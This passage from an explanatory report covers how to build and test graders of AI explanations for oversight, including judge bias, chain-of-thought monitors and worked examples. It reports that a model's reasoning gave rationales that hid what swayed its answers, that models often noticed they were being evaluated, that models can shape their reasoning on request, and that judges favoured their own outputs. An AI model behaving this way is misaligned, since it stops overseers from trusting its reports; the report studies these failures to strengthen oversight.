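The score fell reliably for all but the last judge, though the fall for Llama 3.3 70B was tiny. The design cannot separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number and layout. On one creative text, GPT-4.1 gave 5.00 without the extra information, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with an earlier score. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference on that text, so a check for whether new scores rise and fall with earlier ones would have missed the bias.

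The researchers also used 441 messages that people had classified for a company's compliance system. When GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that another model had misclassified, it corrected 21.6% when it could not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it could see the label and related information. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 wrong labels for messages that the other model had classified correctly. Of the 167 that GPT-4.1 classified correctly by itself, it changed 17 to the wrong label.

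A warning to disregard the earlier evaluation had mixed results. It removed the average loss of accuracy in the second group of messages. But when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the drop was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it, and step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant information out of the prompt wherever possible.

The second judge should also make different mistakes from the first. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers from other developers on the same 150 planted errors. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper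 model, did no better than a fresh Claude review.

Judges from different families still share many beliefs. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models were more correlated, so using a second family may offer less protection as models improve. A person should review cases where two judges disagree, but agreement is weak evidence that prior knowledge did not affect their grades.

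Averaging a panel's grades can also hide bias. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate the same answers with and without six other people's responses in view. When those people were right, Mistral 7B tended to raise its ratings, while GPT-4o and three other judges tended to lower theirs. Opposite shifts can cancel in an average even though the extra context affected most of the judges.

### A line-up of outputs

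An evidence line-up can be adapted for judge models by showing the judge one explanation and several possible outputs, then asking which output the explanation describes. A rubric judge that sees only the real output may assume that the explanation fits it, whereas a line-up gives the judge no reason to favor any output in advance.

Suppose a target model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and explains, "I chose the country's largest city." The line-up might contain Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A judge that follows the explanation picks Sydney, while one that relies on its knowledge of capitals picks Canberra. Evaluators know that the target answered Sydney, so they can count every other choice as an error and measure how often the judge fails.

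The line-up is less useful when the target model answers "Canberra", because the judge can pick that without reading the explanation. Evaluators can check for this by running the same line-up without the explanation. The line-up is unfair if the judge still picks the target model's answer much more often than one time in four. When the target model answers incorrectly, leaving the correct answer out of the line-up would help, though the judge may also know that people often mistake Sydney for the capital.

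Line-ups do not stop leakage. If the explanation says "I chose Sydney because it is the largest city", the judge can match the name and ignore the reason. Near-identical alternatives also make the line-up harder, as in Denamganaï's test with verbalizers. Some line-ups should omit the target model's output and allow the answer "none of these", to catch a judge that always finds a match.

### Running the same judge again

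Judge models are much easier to retest than human examiners because a new session carries no memory of previous ones, whereas an expert may recognize a fingerprint from an earlier test. Evaluators can show a model the same explanation with and without a label minutes apart, and any consistent difference comes from the label. They can also repeat the identical prompt to measure how much the verdict varies by chance.

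This works only if the sessions are separate. Some systems save notes or user histories between conversations, and a provider may update the model between two runs. Once researchers publish a test, later models may learn its items in training and so have prior knowledge that earlier judges lacked.

Repeated runs also can't replace a varied set of texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran each judge 100 times on every combination of text, prompt and randomness setting. This gives precise averages for their 20 texts, but they rightly based their confidence intervals on the number of texts, not the number of runs.

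Evaluators can erase a judge model's memory of a previous session, but not what it learned in training. This means they can't run the same judge with and without its knowledge of Aristotle, the way they can compare prompts with and without a mention of an author. They can only approximate that comparison by using a less informed judge, which may also be worse at interpreting text, or an unfamiliar item, which may also be harder.

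## How should an explanation grader for oversight be built and tested?

Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Its best earlier tests depended on subtle misbehavior that recent models rarely showed, so the results no longer meant much. Mayne and colleagues call this a vanishing signal. They designed their prediction test partly to avoid it, because even a well-behaved model has to change its answers when the relevant facts change.

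Anthropic still expected Sonnet 4.5's reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety. It had reviewed a large sample of reasoning from late in training and a smaller set of audit transcripts, and found no reasoning that was highly surprising or clearly misleading about what the model did next. A review like this can catch a model that writes one thing and does another, but it is much less likely to catch a plausible false reason, because a reason that fits readers' expectations doesn't surprise them.

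### What developers measure now

OpenAI has since published tests on a larger scale. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a second model, called the monitor, reads the target model's reasoning and answers a question about its behavior. The 13 evaluations are of three types:

- In intervention tests, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must detect whether the change affected the answer.
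- In process tests, a problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome-property tests, the monitor must predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The monitor acts as a judge, so its prior knowledge can affect these scores too. OpenAI found that larger and more capable monitors generally did better with the same target model. OpenAI's score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that gives the same verdict every time scores zero.

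In December 2025, OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models to be fairly monitorable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, described GPT-5.5 as mostly similar to earlier models. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained less of the evidence that monitors need than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

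Most of the decrease came from Astra writing very short reasoning or none. But in two test environments, the gap remained when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length. One tests whether a patient's opinion sways the model's answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a grader should read the answer as well as the reasoning.

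OpenAI ran each test with a monitor that saw only the reasoning, one that saw only the actions and outputs, and one that saw everything. Comparing them shows how much the reasoning adds. But none of the three read another model's reasoning as a control, so the comparison can't separate information specific to Astra from what a monitor could guess from any sensible rationale. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same developer as the target model.

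OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools, both inside the company and in its products, and the internal system alerts people who can stop the work. The company regards monitoring as an extra layer of protection and relies mainly on the model being well aligned.

### A procedure

The procedure below combines steps that researchers have mostly tested separately. The last step comes from *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, in which Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) break an explanation into claims and test each one by changing the input and rerunning the target model.

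| Step | Tested or proposed? |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask the target model each altered question several times and record its usual answer. | Mayne and colleagues did this for two models. |
| 2. Have each judge answer the altered questions for itself, before it sees anything from the target model. | Hase and Potts compared the two models' own answers when choosing questions. |
| 3. Choose questions so that the judge and the target model disagree on about half of them. | Hase and Potts selected disagreements. The even split is a proposal. |
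| 4. Have the judge predict the target model's answers in five conditions, each in a fresh session. | Mayne and colleagues tested three of the conditions. The full set is a proposal. |
| 5. Repeat step 4 with judges from several model families, and report each judge separately. | Mayne and colleagues tested five judges. |
| 6. Check important claims by changing the input and running the target model again. | Kim and colleagues tested this on game-playing models and simple classifiers. |

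The target model has to answer the same question more than once because its answers vary, and Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that even removing a comma can change an answer. When the model is nearly as likely to give one answer as another, a fully faithful explanation would mention this, but Mayne and colleagues never saw an explanation that did.

The judge should give its own answer first because seeing the target model's answer might change its answer. It should also answer each question several times. If evaluators select disagreements between the two models from a single reply, they will sometimes pick a question the judge got wrong by chance. The judge's accuracy on that question will then improve on the next attempt, regardless of what it reads.

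Keeping only the questions on which the two models disagree would let a judge get every yes/no prediction right by always choosing the opposite of its own answer. Including questions on which they agree exposes this strategy. It also shows whether explanations ever lead the judge to abandon a correct prediction.

The judges won't all disagree with the target model on the same questions. Evaluators could choose the questions using one judge, give them to every judge, and split each judge's results by whether its own answers match the target's. The altered questions should also stay close to the originals. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to five features of a record to change, explanations helped less than when they allowed only one.

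For doubtful cases, OpenAI has tried simply asking the target model afterwards whether it used a hint or did anything improper. This gave monitors more useful information, but far more of it was in the model's new reasoning than in its reply to the user. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

### An example with 400 questions

Suppose a shop uses a model to decide on refunds. The model refuses a refund to a customer who bought a kettle in a sale and has no receipt. The altered question describes the same request with a receipt. The judge would approve the refund, but the target model refuses again because it never refunds sale items.

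The evaluators write 400 altered questions of this kind, all with yes/no answers. The judge always sees the original request, the target model's decision on it and the altered request. The five conditions differ in what else it reads. All the figures here are invented:

| What else the judge reads | Example | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 248 | 62% |
| The answer restated | "I refused this refund." | 256 | 64% |
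| A substitute explanation from another model that also refused | "There is no receipt, so nothing proves the purchase." | 296 | 74% |
| The target model's own explanation | "The customer bought the kettle in a sale, and I don't refund sale items." | 320 | 80% |
| The same explanation with its key claim reversed | "The customer bought the kettle in a sale, but I refund sale items like any others." | 192 | 48% |

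On the kettle question, only the target model's own explanation leads to the right prediction. Over all 400 questions, explanations raise accuracy by 18 points, which is 47% of the possible improvement.

Restating the answer should add almost nothing, because the judge has already seen it. The 2-point rise amounts to eight questions and could be due to chance. A large rise would suggest a fault in the test, such as the judge overlooking the original answer in a long prompt.

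Substitutes add another 10 points, either through shared reasons or by prompting the judge to use its knowledge of refunds. Neither requires the target model's own account.

The remaining 6 points are the best evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the target model. Substitutes provide two-thirds of the gain in this example, but they provided about nine-tenths in the experiments of Mayne and colleagues, so the remainder there was a smaller share.

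Evaluators can test whether the judge uses an explanation by reversing its key claim. The judge's accuracy falls from 80% with the original explanation to 48% with the reversed one. It must have been following the claim, because a judge that ignored the text would have stayed near 62%, its accuracy with no explanation. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because the evaluators might have reversed a minor claim or left the same information in another sentence. The reversed version also has to read naturally, or the judge may dismiss it as a mistake.

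The 18-point gain looks very different when the evaluators divide the questions by the judge's own answers:

| Judge's own answer | Questions | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target model's | 200 | 180 (90%) | 186 (93%) | 3 |
| Different | 200 | 68 (34%) | 134 (67%) | 33 |
| All | 400 | 248 (62%) | 320 (80%) | 18 |

Of the 72 additional correct predictions, 66 are on questions where the judge would have answered differently from the target model. The judge's initial accuracy on these questions was 34%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, which shows how strongly it expected the target model to share its views. An explanation that only made the judge doubt itself could raise this accuracy to 50%, but it would also lower the judge's 90% accuracy on questions where the two models agreed. That accuracy instead rose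 slightly, so doubt alone can't explain the gain.

Evaluators can also use the 33 points to calculate how much a more typical set of questions would have hidden. If the judge and the target model agreed on 85% of requests in everyday use, accuracy would rise 7.5 points, from 81.6% to 89.1%. Evaluators should report this reweighted figure too, because the 18 points depend on their having chosen to include so many disagreements.

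### How certain is the 6-point advantage?

The judge predicts the same 400 answers with each kind of explanation, so only the questions on which one prediction is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Suppose there are 80 of these discordant pairs, or 20%. For a 6-point advantage, the target model's own explanation must be the better one in 52 pairs and the substitute in 28. The 95% margin of error is

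1.96 × √(52 + 28 − (52 − 28)² / 400) / 400 = 0.043

or about 4 points. The true advantage could therefore plausibly lie anywhere between 1.7 and 10.3 points.

This calculation treats the questions as independent. If the evaluators wrote four altered questions for each of 100 explanations, one misleading explanation could make all four predictions wrong. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between such questions, the margin grows to about 5.5 points, and the advantage is barely distinguishable from zero. Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because they all read the same explanations.

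Real advantages may be much smaller. Mayne and colleagues found roughly one extra correct prediction in 100. If 20% of pairs are discordant, evaluators would need about 7,700 independent questions to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point. The advantage also varied by subject, from 0.9 points of normalized gain on dilemmas about self-driving cars to 4.6 on breast cancer records. A test of 400 questions can therefore detect a large advantage, but a result near zero doesn't show that the explanations contain no self-knowledge.

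### Which judges?

A weak judge can miss what an explanation contains. When Kim and colleagues replaced their evaluator with a smaller model from the same series, scores fell, although their own method still came first. Evaluators could test for this weakness by writing a simple program that refuses refunds only for sale items and giving the judge an explanation that states this rule in full. Any competent reader should then predict nearly all of the program's decisions, so a judge that gets only 75% right is too weak.

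A strong judge has the opposite problem, because it often doesn't need the explanation. The two strongest judges in the study by Mayne and colleagues gained only about 5 points from explanations. Choosing questions on which the judge disagrees with the target model gives the judge more room to improve. But a strong judge can still supply reasoning that a vague explanation leaves out, so comparing the explanation with substitutes matters most for strong judges.

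Developers rely heavily on judges from the target model's own family, which share much of its knowledge. Most of a later Anthropic system card was Claude evaluating Claude, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Another critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, warns that when evaluators come largely from one family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Anthropic tests its models for favoritism. For Sonnet 4.5, it asked Claude models to choose the best of several poems, each labeled with the name of the AI model that supposedly wrote it. As a control, it replaced the names with code names. All four Claude models tested were significantly more likely to choose a poem labeled as their own, though Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased. The effect seems to have shrunk since then. According to hugobowne's *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card for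 Claude Mythos Preview, telling the model that Claude had written a transcript changed its rating by less than 0.2 points out of 10.

This eases the concern about labels but doesn't address shared knowledge. Mayne and colleagues found no consistent pattern across their judges. The Gemma judge seemed to favor Gemma explanations, the two OpenAI judges showed no preference for GPT-5 models, and the Gemini judge gained relatively little from Gemini explanations.

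A reasonable panel would have at least three judges from different model families, none from the target model's own family. Evaluators could add a judge from the target's family as a separate check. If no judge sees the explanations and this one still predicts the target better than equally capable judges from other families, shared knowledge is a likely reason.

Small panels may be enough for ranking models. Mayne and colleagues compared the rankings from every possible panel of four of their five judges, and agreement was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.91 for panels of three and 0.86 for pairs. Overlap somewhat inflates these figures, because any two panels of four share three members. Agreement on rankings also doesn't mean the judges agree on how useful the explanations are.

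Evaluators should report each judge's results separately, partly because an average gain of 6 points could come from three judges that each gained 6, or from one that gained 18 and two that gained nothing. They should also decide in advance when to exclude a judge, for example if reversing the explanation's key claim hardly changes the judge's predictions. Otherwise they could drop whichever judges gave unwelcome results.

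If people will read the explanations, some of the judges should be people. Kim and colleagues had no human participants and acknowledge that their results need to be checked with them. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading explanations but hardly more accurate, and a panel of models would not reveal that.

### Invented rules and facts

Kim and colleagues show how much a familiar subject can raise an explanation's score. They used classifiers trained on well-known data about diabetes, credit and reoffending. An evaluator read each explanation and predicted whether a given change to a record would raise or lower the classifier's estimate, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model that explained the classifiers without any tool to examine them scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 scored by the researchers' own method, which tests its claims on the classifier.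 The language model had presumably learned that high blood sugar goes with diabetes, as the classifiers had.

Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each classifier's data and retrained the classifier. The language model's score fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text, or 0.60 according to its table. On the reoffending task, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.54, close to chance. The claim-testing method's score stayed at 0.71. Retraining also changes a classifier in other ways, so they treat the result as a diagnostic.

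For their main test, they trained three models to play Crafter, a survival game, with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is a poor guide to what a particular player will do. The language model without tools scored 0.14, and claim-testing scored 0.46. Asking the explainer to reflect on its draft without testing anything gave 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests.

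Even with claim-testing, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The evaluator also based its predictions on what each explanation claimed, so an explanation that made a few simple claims may have faced easier tests. Choosing a fixed set of questions before anyone reads the explanations avoids this problem.

Evaluators could do something similar with the refund model by training it to refuse any order whose number ends in 7, a rule that no judge would expect. But reporting a single planted rule is a different task from reporting a tendency that a model picked up from millions of documents. It may be easier, or it may be harder, as with the invented people in PersonaQA, whose details the verbalizers could not recover. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that artificial inputs may contain hidden patterns that a model can exploit, and that unnatural inputs can provoke unusual behavior such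 as refusals.

Planted rules are therefore most useful for testing the grader. In the proposed check, the evaluators, who know the real rule, write one true explanation ("The order number ends in 7") and one that is plausible but false ("There is no receipt"), and see which one gets the higher grade. If the false one does, the grader is rewarding plausibility. The evaluators should report how many false explanations the grader catches and how many true ones it wrongly rejects. Once the grader passes, they can use it on ordinary questions.

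### What a passing score can assure

If the refund model passes with every judge, the overseers know that its explanations helped those judges predict its decisions on requests like the ones tested, and helped more than another model's explanations did. They will probably want to know more.

Evaluators will want to know how bad the worst explanations are. Mayne and colleagues describe their own score as an average that may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. In the 400-question example, four explanations that concealed something dangerous would change the score by at most one point if each affected a single question. Even if the evaluators checked 400 random explanations and found none misleading, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence, or 7,500 misleading explanations in a million.

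Failures can also cluster around particular features. In the breast cancer data, all five judges predicted wrongly 1.83 times as often when the altered record differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. In the income data, changes to race, sex or age made almost no difference to this rate. Reporting results separately for each subject and feature would show overseers where to be careful.

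A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for misbehavior and found references to being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not strong evidence either way. The same caution applies to explanations a model writes when it recognizes a test. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether faithfulness in harmless settings carries over to those where a model has a reason to hide something.

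Training a model against the grader would weaken the assurance further, because the model could learn what satisfies the judge. Hase and Potts have already trained models on a judge's predictions, and Mayne and colleagues suggest using their score in the same way. Current models are also increasingly able to control their reasoning when asked. OpenAI told its models how to write their reasoning, for example, using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, so this ability can grow without such training.

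Anthropic reported in its *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. One proposal for developers who do train on explanations is to keep some judges and questions out of the training entirely. This would stop working if developers repeatedly used the reserved judges to choose between versions of a model.

Finally, an explanation can predict a model's decisions without giving their cause. Suppose the refund model refuses to refund any order with a discount code, whether or not the item was in a sale, and every sale purchase in the test happens to have a code. "I don't refund sale items" then predicts every decision and earns full credit. The evaluators could discover the mistake by removing the code from an order and running the model again, as in step 6, but only if they thought to test the code. The difference hardly matters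 to a manager who wants to know how many refunds to expect, but it would matter a great deal to an auditor who knew that the shop sends discount codes only to certain neighborhoods.
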